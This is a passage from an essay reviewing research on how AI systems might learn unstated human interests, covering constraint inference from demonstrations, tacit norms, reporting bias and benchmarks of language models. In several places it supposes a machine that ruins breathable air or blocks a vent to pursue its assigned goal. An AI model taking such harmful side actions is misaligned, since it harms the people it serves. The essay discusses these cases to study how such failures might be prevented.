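Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah". A program trained directly on the true reward for running forwards scored 13,236. Their method scored 4,591 after seeing a single snapshot of that program running, and 6,917 after seeing ten. It also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from one snapshot. But on running backwards, their method scored 5,730, while a cruder method that rewarded states for resembling the snapshot scored 12,443. A snapshot of a running cheetah includes the speed of its joints, so it already shows much of the task.

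They also successfully repeated the 2019 room experiments, but with the original hand-made features, because their program could not learn that a square was a door. The experiments with simulated bodies tested whether the method could copy a skill, not whether it could avoid side effects. The evidence that a program can learn to leave vases unbroken from the state of a room therefore still comes from small grids where someone had already listed "broken vase" as a feature.

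Lindner and colleagues give two further reasons why surroundings can mislead. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to tidy it, so the mess doesn't show how clean he wants it to be. And most places are shaped by many people, each limited by the others, while the algorithm assumes a single person. In the house with the lodger who hates the walking camera, a robot that assumed one person had arranged everything would conclude from the camera that the occupants like being watched.

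### Oxygen, which nobody put there

Shah and colleagues point out a limit of their algorithm that applies to background interests. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this because the oxygen is there "in spite of human action". They thought this limit mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems.

The algorithm could even mistake something people value for something they dislike. People have made the air dirtier by burning a great deal of fuel. A learner that concluded from a missing battery that Alice disliked batteries might conclude from the smoke that people dislike clean air. To avoid this mistake, it would have to know what people got in return for the smoke and how much they would have given up to prevent it.

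Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a partial answer in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They give three reasons why the present state of the world carries information about what people want: people have improved the world, they continue to improve it, and evolution may have fitted their preferences to it. The third reason applies to oxygen, because humans evolved to need the air they had.

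They use this to define a catastrophe. The *baseline value* V∅ is how well things would go if nobody deployed the machine. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the worth of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a random arrangement of the world at every moment. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥).

In their example grid, the baseline is worth about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they will go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so a machine that brought the total down to 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5. They also consider a player who has spent a long time building a city in the game Minecraft. A random arrangement of a billion blocks would almost certainly contain no city, which would be a disaster for the player.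 It would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player especially hates, such as buildings shaped like giant spiders, so a malicious machine could do far worse.

The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect large losses from rearranging the world without regard to people, but it doesn't identify which features of the world make the present good. For example, humans evolved in air that is nearly 1% argon, which they don't need. The argument also fits some background interests, such as breathable air, better than others. People built systems to supply steady power, so a learner can find evidence of that interest in cables and power stations. Neither evolution nor infrastructure gives a learner much evidence of the interest in not being followed everywhere, which was safe for most people mainly because following them all would have cost too much.

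### Rules inferred from shortcuts that people pass up

The second line of research examines what people could have gained by behaving differently. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) described a program that generates unsafe paths and combines them with safe demonstrations to work out which regions are off limits. It looks for limits that several tasks share. For example, every car has to avoid the scene of an accident, wherever it is going.

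Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to rank the possible rules. They assume that the learner already knows the reward function for the task, such as reaching a goal by a short path. Without any rule, the probability of each path is

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z,

where R is the path's reward and Z is the sum of the exponentials for all possible paths. A rule removes the forbidden paths from Z, which makes every remaining path more probable. If a person free of the rule would take a forbidden path with probability p, then n independent demonstrations that all obey the rule favour it by

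(1 / (1 − p))ⁿ to 1.

The best rule is therefore the one that forbids the most probable paths without forbidding anything the demonstrators did.

Suppose a person without a rule against a shortcut would take it 30% of the time, while a person with the rule would never take it. The chance of avoiding it on each occasion is then 0.7 without the rule and 1 with it, so ten avoidances in a row are about 35 times as likely if the person has the rule. If the person without the rule would take the shortcut only 0.01% of the time, ten avoidances are just 1.001 times as likely with the rule, and it would take about 35,700 avoidances to reach a ratio of 35. If the shortcut was never available, the chance of taking it is zero either way, and no number of avoidances is evidence for the rule.

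The bonfire is the favourable case because the temptation is strong, so p is high and a few trips to the landfill are good evidence. The five-hour option that ruins the air is the unfavourable case because p was zero until the machine found that option.

Scobee and Sastry's method missed a restriction in their test on a grid. Simulated travellers had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right under several restrictions. From 100 demonstrations, the method found a forbidden kind of terrain, a forbidden move and forbidden squares. It didn't find the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because travellers heading for the bottom right would rarely do that anyway. The ban was as strict as the others, and it would matter as soon as a traveller had to go the other way.

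They also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method first learned a reward function from people crossing the empty space, then inferred from the detours that something was in the middle. It didn't mark every square of the obstacle, but the squares it did mark made people unlikely to visit the others. It also marked three squares by mistake.

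Errors of that sort are hard to avoid, because banning everything the demonstrators didn't do always fits the demonstrations best. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple ban at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off as a balance between the probability of the demonstrations and the size of the set of bans. This preference for few bans acts as a prior against background interests, because a ban that explains nothing in the demonstrations is never added, however much people would want it.

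Their method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood, but other papers relax the requirement. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) replaces bans with learned penalties, so a driver may break the speed limit in an emergency. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning limits that hold only on average, such as using no more than three units of energy per trip. Such violations are useful evidence because a driver who speeds to the hospital helps set an upper limit on how much drivers care about the rule. Refusals alone can't do this.

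### When a limit hides the reward

Constraint inference usually assumes the reward function is known. Gaurav and colleagues explain that it is difficult to tell whether someone is obeying a limit, pursuing a reward or doing both. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) studied the opposite case, where the learner knows the limits and has to find the reward function. They proved that a binding limit makes the reward function harder to identify.

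In their simplest example, a person has two actions, worth 0 and 2. Under the standard model, a person without a limit would take the better action about 88% of the time. If a limit allows it at most 75% of the time, the person takes it exactly 75% of the time, and would do the same if it were worth 3 or 300. Any advantage of at least 1.1 produces this behaviour, so a learner that knows about the limit can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1.

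A learner that doesn't know about the limit has a worse problem. It concludes that the advantage is exactly 1.1, which predicts the better action 75% of the time. This fits the behaviour perfectly, so the learner finds no sign of a rule. It would also predict that a person free of any rule would take the better action 75% of the time, when the true figure is 88%. To detect a rule, the learner needs to know from another source what people would do without one. Scobee and Sastry's walkers provided that information by first crossing the empty floor.

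Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's general theorem describes all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Each limit that binds enlarges this set, because the learner can add any positive multiple of what the limit restricts to the reward without changing the behaviour. They also proved, for a broad class of models, that a learned reward function is guaranteed to work under slightly different dynamics and with any limits only if it matches the true one up to a constant. Demonstrations can't identify the reward function this precisely if it may take any form and there is more than one state, but they can if the learner knows a short list of features that the reward depends on and no combination of those features can imitate the effect of a limit.

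An observer can therefore miss limits that don't bind, and can't see how much people want what lies beyond those that do. A machine that changes which limits bind may need to know both.

### More people and more tasks

One reply is that watching one person do one task reveals too little. An interest that is safe in one task may be at risk in another, and a learner can combine evidence from both. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a friend in a kitchen, who is expected not to break the plates while making toast or washing up, although nobody says so. The rule is the same in both tasks but the rewards differ, so demonstrations of both should reveal more of the rule than either alone.

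They set this up as a game between two programs. One looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward in each task while respecting the current guess at the rule. The other changes the rule to penalise this behaviour as much as possible compared with what the experts did. If the first program finds it can save time by dropping plates into the sink, and no expert does that, the second makes the rule forbid it. Using many tasks also reduces overcaution. A learner trained only on demonstrations of toast-making might forbid opening the dishwasher, but it will drop that ban once the demonstrations include someone washing up.

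The odds from separate tasks multiply, so watching a wider range of tasks can reveal more than watching the same tasks more often. Suppose a learner watches 50 household tasks, ten times each, and only one of them offers a shortcut that breaks plates. If nobody takes the shortcut, and careless people would take it 30% of the time, the record favours the rule against breaking plates by 35 to 1. The other 490 demonstrations don't change that figure, and were worth collecting only because nobody knew in advance which task would matter.

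Recovering a rule exactly can require a wide variety of expert behaviour. In the case Kim and colleagues analyse, the learner needs as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions. None can be a mixture of the others, and each must go as far as the rule allows. A 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves would require 648 experts. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" for realistic problems and aim to match the experts' safety and performance on the tasks demonstrated. That is a sensible goal for a kitchen robot, but it doesn't cover a machine that takes on a task no expert has done.

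Different people face different risks, just as different tasks do, so a learner could use a diver's choices about air to protect an office worker, whose air is rarely at risk. This requires assuming that both people value the same thing. The assumption is safe for air but less safe for not being followed by a robot, since some people may enjoy the company.

### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

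More recent methods handle harder rules and need less dangerous data. *ILCL* (2025) learns rules about the order of events, such as doing one thing before another, and tests them in new, randomly generated environments. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the multi-task approach to train a safety function that a controller can use to keep a machine out of forbidden states.

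Other work casts doubt on inferring a rule from an avoided shortcut. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers skilled people whose controls limit what they can demonstrate. For example, someone using a joystick that moves a robot arm in only one direction at a time has to move it in slow, separate stages, even though they would be happy for it to sweep straight to the target. The paper's method searches for faster ways to do the task without those limits, and it found more efficient solutions than standard methods did. A program that infers rules from the same recordings could forbid the straight sweep.

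Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both what an agent won't do and what it can't do. In their example of a car, a speed limit rules out going above 100 km/h and a weak engine rules out accelerating above 4 m/s². The car's recorded trips never exceed either limit, but a robot with a better engine should ignore the second and keep to the first. The same ambiguity affects background interests. People have never emptied a city of breathable air in an afternoon, and this may be because they couldn't, because they wouldn't, or both. A machine that can do it needs to distinguish these explanations, but it can't do so just from the fact that nobody has done it.

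A learner can reduce the ambiguity by choosing which demonstrations it sees. The program in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does this by picking the start and goal of the next demonstration. In the room with the far-away vase, it could ask Alice to walk from the purple door to her own door, which would put the vase in her way. The robot could then learn from her detour without her having to break anything. But the program will arrange this test only if it is already uncertain about the vase, and Alice's detour counts as evidence only if she could have taken the shortcut.

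Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe a program that generates the avoided shortcuts itself. Some earlier methods needed recordings that might include dangerous behaviour to show what experts were avoiding. This program uses safe demonstrations to learn how the machine moves, then generates slightly different movements that would have scored higher and treats them as probably forbidden. In simulated robot control tasks, it learned safer limits from less data than earlier methods that also worked from fixed recordings.

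The method works best when experts come close to the limit. In the equations Zhang and colleagues use, a limit that the experts don't reach has a multiplier of zero, and their training procedure includes a term that favours limits close to what the experts did. The imagined shortcuts also stay near the demonstrations, where the learned model of movement is reliable. For a robot arm moving around an obstacle, the shortcut is a few centimetres away, so the program can find it. A shortcut that only a new machine could take may be far from anything in the demonstrations, and nothing in the method leads the program to generate it.

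## The view that a learner can infer unstated rules as people do

People who start a new job or move to a new country have to learn rules that nobody lists for them, and most of them manage. Within a few weeks, a new employee knows which jokes are acceptable and whose chair to leave empty, even though colleagues rarely mention or break these rules. These are *tacit norms*, social rules that people follow and enforce but rarely state. Some researchers want machines to learn norms as newcomers do. A machine that could learn a rule that nobody states or breaks might also learn the rules that protect background interests.

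### Rules that become visible when someone breaks them

Garfinkel (1967) complained in *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities* that sociologists start from the familiar scenes of everyday life but have few methods for finding out what makes them familiar. His method, the breaching experiment, was to disrupt an ordinary scene and watch how people reacted. In one experiment, he told students to behave like lodgers in their own homes. Scambler writes in *Sociological Theorists* that they did this for between 15 minutes and an hour at a time, and were especially polite, cautious and formal.

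The families could not make sense of it. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, things went back to normal once the students explained, but most families were not amused. One student's sister replied, "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know." A household robot that had learned good manners from how people treat strangers could easily make the same mistake, because it would have no reason to think that a mother might mind her son asking permission to open the fridge.

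The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested a rule of the New York subway, that a healthy passenger does not ask a stranger for a seat. He and John Sabini published the results in 1978. According to *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat* (2015), ten students worked in pairs, with one asking and the other observing. Each was responsible for 14 trials, split evenly between men and women and between people under and over 40. In the simplest of four wordings, they asked 41 riders, "Excuse me. May I have your seat?", and 68% of them stood up or moved over. In another, Slate reports, the student added an excuse such as "I can't read my book standing up".

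The riders' behaviour shows little sign of a rule. A learner that recorded only requests and results would conclude that asking is a good way to get a seat. The evidence for the rule is that passengers hardly ever ask and that the students found asking so hard. Reporters from the New York Times later repeated the study, and *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat? Milgram Strikes Again* identifies the askers' anxiety as one of the most interesting results of both the original and the repeat.

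Even when someone breaks a rule, bystanders often don't react. The Psychologist reports on research by Berger and Hevenstone into how people responded to littering in Bern and New York. In Bern, nearly half of the acts drew some response, but this was usually a shake of the head, a muttered remark or someone tidying up, and only 10% of the acts led anyone to intervene directly. In New York, about a third drew a response and 4% a direct intervention. A learner that recognised only direct interventions would have to watch 17 acts of littering in New York to have an even chance of seeing one.

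Breaking rules to discover them is also a poor method when the damage is permanent. Garfinkel's students could apologise at the end of the hour, but an apology would not repair the harm if a machine took away people's air to test whether they minded. Newcomers mostly learn rules by watching people follow them.

### Learning from examples of what people do

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) write in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that, except in law, people rarely spell out everything a rule covers. They cite an analysis of family conversations in which parents seldom explained moral rules to young children, and mostly said "no!" or "don't!" when they did. Yet children have a subtle understanding of rules by the age of three. Partington and colleagues compare learning rules to learning the word "dog", which a child can do without hearing a list of everything that isn't a dog.

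A statistical argument known as the *size principle* offers an explanation. Suppose an office has ten rooms, five downstairs and five upstairs. A new employee sees colleagues eat lunch four times, always downstairs. Perhaps people may eat only in the five downstairs rooms, or perhaps they may eat in all ten. If they choose evenly among the rooms they are allowed to use, the probability of any particular sequence of n lunches in permitted rooms is

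P(sequence | s rooms allowed) = (1/s)ⁿ.

The probability of the four observed lunches, all downstairs, is (1/5)⁴ if there are five permitted rooms and (1/10)⁴ if there are ten. The observations therefore favour the narrower rule by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Both rules allow everything the employee saw, but under the wider rule it would be a coincidence that nobody ate upstairs. If the employee began by thinking the wider rule 100 times more likely, it would still be about 6 times more likely after four lunches, and the narrower rule would become the more likely one only after seven.

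Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, describes the size principle as giving more weight to hypotheses that pick out fewer objects, and considers it far from settled whether the principle is a general law of learning. The principle also depends on how the examples are chosen. If the employee had chosen four downstairs rooms and asked a colleague about each, four answers of "yes, that's fine" would fit both rules equally well.

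The same reasoning applies to examples of people breaking a rule. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used it to explain why people distinguish between causing harm and allowing it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post on their experiments, participants saw examples of violations and then judged new cases. When every example showed someone causing a bad outcome, participants counted other acts that caused such outcomes as violations, but not failures to prevent them. They counted failures to prevent bad outcomes as violations only if the examples had included such failures.

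Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, point out that participants needed only one example to conclude that a rule covered acts but not failures to act. The size principle alone would not support so strong a conclusion. If half of all violations of the wider rule were failures to act, one example would favour the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned from experience that most rules concern acts, and so expect a new rule to do the same. A machine with the same expectation might learn that it must not poison the air in a building, yet still treat letting the ventilation fail as permissible.

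*Learning social rules* accepts that people learn this way but objects that they can also ask what a rule is for. Someone who knows a rule's purpose can spot a loophole and close it. Suppose a tenant learns that nobody may light a barbecue indoors. Taken narrowly, the rule covers only barbecues. But a tenant who understands that it keeps the air breathable will also refuse to run a petrol generator in the hall, even if no neighbour has ever run one there.

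The most promising feature of this view is that norms can pass on evidence of an interest from people who faced a threat to people who never have. The tenant may never have had to choose between clean air and anything else, but follows a rule made by people who did. To use that evidence, though, a machine would need to know what barbecues and generators do to air, which it can't learn by watching people eat indoors.

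A learner also has to decide whom a rule covers. Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults and 120 children members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds used the statistical pattern in the examples to judge whether the rule also applied to the other group. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply it to both groups whatever the pattern. Overall, participants favoured inclusive rules more than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. A similar bias could be useful in a machine, since most of the rules it sees were made with only people in mind.

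### An act that nobody could perform

The office example assumed that people who were free to eat anywhere would eat upstairs half the time. If the upstairs rooms were cold and dark, they might eat there only once in a hundred lunches, and four lunches downstairs would be very weak evidence of a rule against eating upstairs. The odds follow the formula given earlier for avoided shortcuts, with lunch upstairs as the shortcut.

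| Share of lunches upstairs without a rule | Odds for the rule after 4 lunches downstairs | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 to 1 | over 10³⁰ to 1 |
| 10% | 1.5 to 1 | about 38,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.04 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0%, because the rooms are locked | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

People seem to understand this, at least roughly. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, distinguished two conclusions people can draw when an event is missing from the data: that it is possible but has not happened yet, or that it never happens. Their Bayesian model predicts that people lean further towards "never" when the absence is more surprising. In two experiments, they varied how much people would expect an absence, and people's judgements about the pattern were consistent with the model.

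The ability to infer unstated rules helps a learner with acts that tempt people. If hungry office workers leave the cake on the manager's desk alone, that suggests a rule against eating it. The ability doesn't help with acts that nobody could perform, because those would be missing from the record whether or not a rule forbade them. For example, if people have always eaten lunch downstairs because the upstairs rooms were locked, a machine that can unlock those rooms can't learn from records of the lunches whether people would mind.

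A learner that didn't notice the locks would mistake their effect for a ban, just as a robot might mistake the effect of a car's weak engine for a rule. By the same reasoning, it would conclude that people in 1950 had a rule against carrying mobile phones, because nobody carried one.

### Whether an act without a rule is allowed

When examples leave a case open, people need a default. They may assume that anything not forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call the *Natural Liberty Principle*, or that anything not allowed is forbidden, the *Residual Prohibition Principle*. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people would choose between these defaults according to the kind of rule they had learned. A helpful teacher who knows all the rules will pick the most informative examples. If only a few acts are forbidden, it is quicker to list those, so a list of bans suggests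 that everything else is allowed, while a list of permissions suggests that everything else is forbidden.

In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 80 adults. The participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book that contained only two rules. For half the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, and for the other half, the rules forbade it. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, whether a mouse could visit the green barn. Stegall and colleagues also gave 40 more adults two rules saying that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, and tested all three kinds of rule with 103 children aged four to six.

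| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults: green barn permissible | Adults: green barn forbidden | Children who said the green barn was okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 10 of 33 |

Adults switched their default assumption almost completely depending on the kind of rule. Children mostly did the same, although the younger ones were less likely to treat the green barn as open after hearing two bans. When the rules were about duties, children thought the green barn was off limits, while adults leaned slightly the other way. Nichols and Gaus had also found a bias towards liberty, with participants who learned one ban and one permission tending to assume other acts were allowed.

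For background interests, this default can be dangerous. Parents mostly teach by saying "don't", and many laws and workplace rules are bans too. A machine that treated these bans as a helpful teacher's complete list would take everything else as permitted, including making the air unbreathable. The reasoning works for the mice because the book has only two rules and anyone can visit the green barn. Parents don't give their children a complete list. They leave out whatever their children can't do, so the lack of a ban on such an act shows only that nobody thought one was needed.

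A machine could instead assume that anything people have not approved is forbidden. That would keep the air safe, but a robot with permission to enter the kitchen and the hall would stay out of the bedroom even if it could smell smoke there. People don't rely entirely on either default, because they also consider what an act might do. Nichols and Gaus found that participants were less inclined to assume that an act was allowed when it could cause harm. A machine should make the same adjustment, but the participants already knew what counted as harm, and a machine would have to learn that from somewhere else.

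### What pointless rules reveal

Many of the rules people enforce most often seem to protect nothing. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule *silly* if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes, and *important* if it does, as with speed limits. They stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

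The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows but used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might copy the steps that help an arrow fly and leave out the rest. It would then resemble the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, whom the others mock and who doesn't socialise with the village.

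Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why a group might be better off with rules like these. In their model, members meet in pairs, one as the potential victim of an outsider who may break a rule and the other as a bystander. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Ignoring the small loss from being a punisher, members benefit from belonging to the group if more than half of them are punishers, but nobody knows the true share. When the rule is silly, the potential victim has nothing to lose but still sees whether the bystander is a punisher.

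Each member starts with two numbers, α and β, and adds 1 to α for every punisher they meet and 1 to β for every non-punisher. Their estimate that the next bystander will punish is

α / (α + β).

Someone who starts with prior counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates that 60% of bystanders punish, and meeting one non-punisher lowers this only to 59%. Someone who starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8 also estimates 60%, but one non-punisher lowers it to 40%, which is low enough to make leaving look attractive. Silly rules let a nervous member meet many more bystanders before an important rule is at stake.

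Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated shaking the members' confidence in this way in groups of 100 where 60% were actually punishers. When nine in ten encounters involved silly rules and punishing was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members, even when the group survived. When only 40% were actually punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for the members because staying made them worse off. When everyone already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were a burden with no benefit. A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), applied the idea to programs that learn by trial and error in a group.

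This gives a machine a way to learn about rules it never sees anyone break. If people in an office correct every lapse in the dress code, they would probably also act against a thief, even if there has been no theft for years. Such corrections are frequent, and observing them takes almost no effort.

But it is evidence about whether people enforce their rules, not about what the rules are. The members of the simulated groups know every rule from the start and learn only how many people punish. A newcomer could hear any number of remarks about ties without learning that people also want breathable air. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which a machine treats all the rules it sees enforced as equally important. This works until following every rule becomes burdensome, when the machine should give up the silly ones first. A machine that judged a rule's importance by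 how often people enforce it would do even worse, because it would treat wearing a tie as more important than having breathable air.

### Machines as newcomers

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a group's norms by taking part in it. The researchers put a small model, the newcomer, into a debate with two others about difficult exam questions. The other two followed a norm that the newcomer didn't know, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. If it didn't, they replied only "No response."

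Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 such norms, choosing ones unlikely to appear in a model's training data. A newcomer given only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a leading model. Results improved with a *normative module*, a component that edits the newcomer's reply to fit the norm. Most versions of the module first describe what the norm seems to be. Success still varied a great deal with the kind of norm and the model running the module.

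The models also had trouble distinguishing norms from habits. In a further experiment, individual members of the group had quirks that nobody enforced. One true norm was to include a certain symbol, but a module inferred that every response also needed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Models that followed the norm better also tended to copy the quirks more. Comparing replies the group accepted with those it refused reduced the copying but didn't end it.

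Children copy pointless actions too, but they do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and added quirks that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model they used for the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

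These norms were harder to learn than most office rules because they served no purpose and the refusals never explained what was wrong. So the results don't show how well a model would handle a norm that makes sense, or one it has read about. But the task was in one way easier than learning a background interest, because the group followed the norm in every message and refused every breach.

Copying too much is a fairly harmless fault while a machine has the same options as the people around it. If they don't alter the air, for example, the machine won't either. But once the machine has an option that nobody in the group has had, it has no behaviour to copy.

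## The view that language models already know what goes unsaid

A language model with nobody to copy may still have read something useful about what people value. Few office workers have ever run short of air, so their choices and ratings rarely show that they value it, but a model has read about mining disasters, inquests into gas leaks and fictional crews on failing spaceships. On this view, the model has the missing evidence before anyone gives it a task.

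### What text holds that choices do not

Text, unlike a person's choices, also covers losses that other people suffered or that never happened. News reports describe blackouts in cities the reader has never visited. Complaints to landlords and regulators record what bothered people. Many countries have laws against stalking and air pollution because enough people suffered from them. Most readers of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* have never lived under constant surveillance, but they can tell from the book that they would hate it.

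In the choice model, this evidence changes the learner's prior. The learner that ruined the air to save five hours had assigned only a 3% probability to air having a weight of 100. Suppose that reading about suffocation raises this to 90%. The average weight on air is then 90, so keeping the air scores 91 on average, and the learner rejects even the option that would save 50 hours. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model's starting point can persist through extensive later training, which is useful if the starting point is good but a nuisance if it is arbitrary.

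Developers already rely on models to fill in what users leave out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals and *background desiderata*, which are "implicit standards and preferences a response should conform to". Users may not mention these even when asked to spell out their final goals. For example, a programmer who wants help with code probably wants Claude to keep to the same programming language. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human text plays a large part in its training. They also generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation.

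Background desiderata are a broader category than background interests. The programmer's preference for a language has shaped every file in the project, so a learner can see it, and the programmer would complain at once if Claude switched languages. The programmer's wish to keep breathing is also a background desideratum, but it has left no trace in the code.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains similar guidance. A model should consider the "plausible implicit goals and preferences of stakeholders", including third parties as well as the user. It should generally assume that users want much the same things as "an average, reasonable human being". It should also minimise the chance of "bad surprises", meaning lasting harm the user may not have intended. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. OpenAI's *Our approach to the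 Model Spec* adds that agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are expected to fill in missing details while controlling their effects on the world.

OpenAI also limits what a model may do about unstated goals. The model can suggest how a user might repair a relationship with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. Without such a limit, a model good at guessing what people want could do many things nobody asked for.

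The assumption about the average person lets a model use the experience of miners to protect an office worker who has never thought about air. Text makes this possible for far more interests and people than observed choices do.

Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that language models are good at doing what people mean and that this helps, but he doubts it will be enough in the end. He thinks following the spirit of a rule can have bad consequences once a system is capable enough and under enough logical pressure, and he sees this as the central fact of the future in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Yudkowsky's 2024 note on the Outcome Pump makes the separate point that a model may be able to describe perfectly well what people value without acting on it.

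### What people do not bother to write down

People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what they deal with every day, a tendency researchers call *reporting bias*. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 paper by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme on this bias and how it affects programs that acquire knowledge from text.

Suppose a town has a power cut on one day in 1,000. People write about the power supply on half of the days with a cut, but on only one in 10,000 of the other days. Days with a cut then make up about 83% of the days on which anyone writes about the power supply. A program that treated those days as typical would estimate that the power is usually off.

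The bias makes it harder to learn how often things happen, but it partly helps with learning what people value. Grice's cooperative speaker leaves out the obvious but will write about it at length once it is gone. One bad blackout can produce more text about electricity than years of steady supply. Text understates interests that have been safe for everybody, because nobody has had occasion to describe losing them. A learner that has read widely misses only what no writer has lost or imagined losing, which is much less than what any one person has never had at risk.

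Reporting bias also hides the ordinary arrangements that protect people's interests. People write about carbon monoxide poisoning more readily than about the vent in their kitchen wall. A robot that had read many accounts of poisoning could still block the vent to stop a draught, unless it worked out what the vent was for.

Text also leaves out some people. Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that it disproportionately reflects people who are free to act, such as those who can leave a bad employer or safely call the police. First-hand accounts from people without those freedoms are the hardest to collect. A model's prior may therefore be good for the average writer but bad for someone whose life is very different.

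### Advice for people whose options are missing

To test this, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote 400 messages in which someone asks for help but does not mention the hardship that limits their choices. They based the messages on reports by United Nations agencies and human rights groups, and set them in more than 80 regions. One is from a doctoral student in the United States who cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. People who knew the regions checked a random sample of 200 messages and recognised the writer's situation in 94.5% of them, so the missing information could usually be inferred.

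Fifteen models replied to every message, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. All fifteen scored higher for understanding the writer's situation than for giving advice the writer could follow, by an average of 24%. When a child held in debt bondage at a Pakistani brick kiln asked for help, models told him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

The two scores measure different things, so a 4 for understanding and a 3 for advice do not alone prove that a model failed to use information it had. Comparing models is more informative. The gap between the scores was 28% to 37% for the four weakest models but only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for workable advice. The earlier GPT-5.5 scored 3.72 and 2.75. On this evidence, models are quickly getting better at turning what they infer into usable advice.

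The safety of the advice improved less, from an average score of 2.59 for GPT-5.5 to 3.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the fifteen models. Most of the gain came from a lower risk of physical harm. The score for avoiding social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer, rose only from 2.45 to 2.68. Kimi K2.6's advice was much less workable than GPT-6.1 Sol's but scored almost the same for safety.

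In these messages, a background interest that is usually secure is under threat. Most people who write about the police can call them without fear of arrest, and they rarely say so because it seems obvious. When a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, models advised contacting the local authorities. This advice assumed that the teenager could do so safely, as is normal elsewhere. Considering the average, reasonable human being is a poor way to judge whether someone can safely report a crime, even though it works well for simpler questions such as whether they want air.

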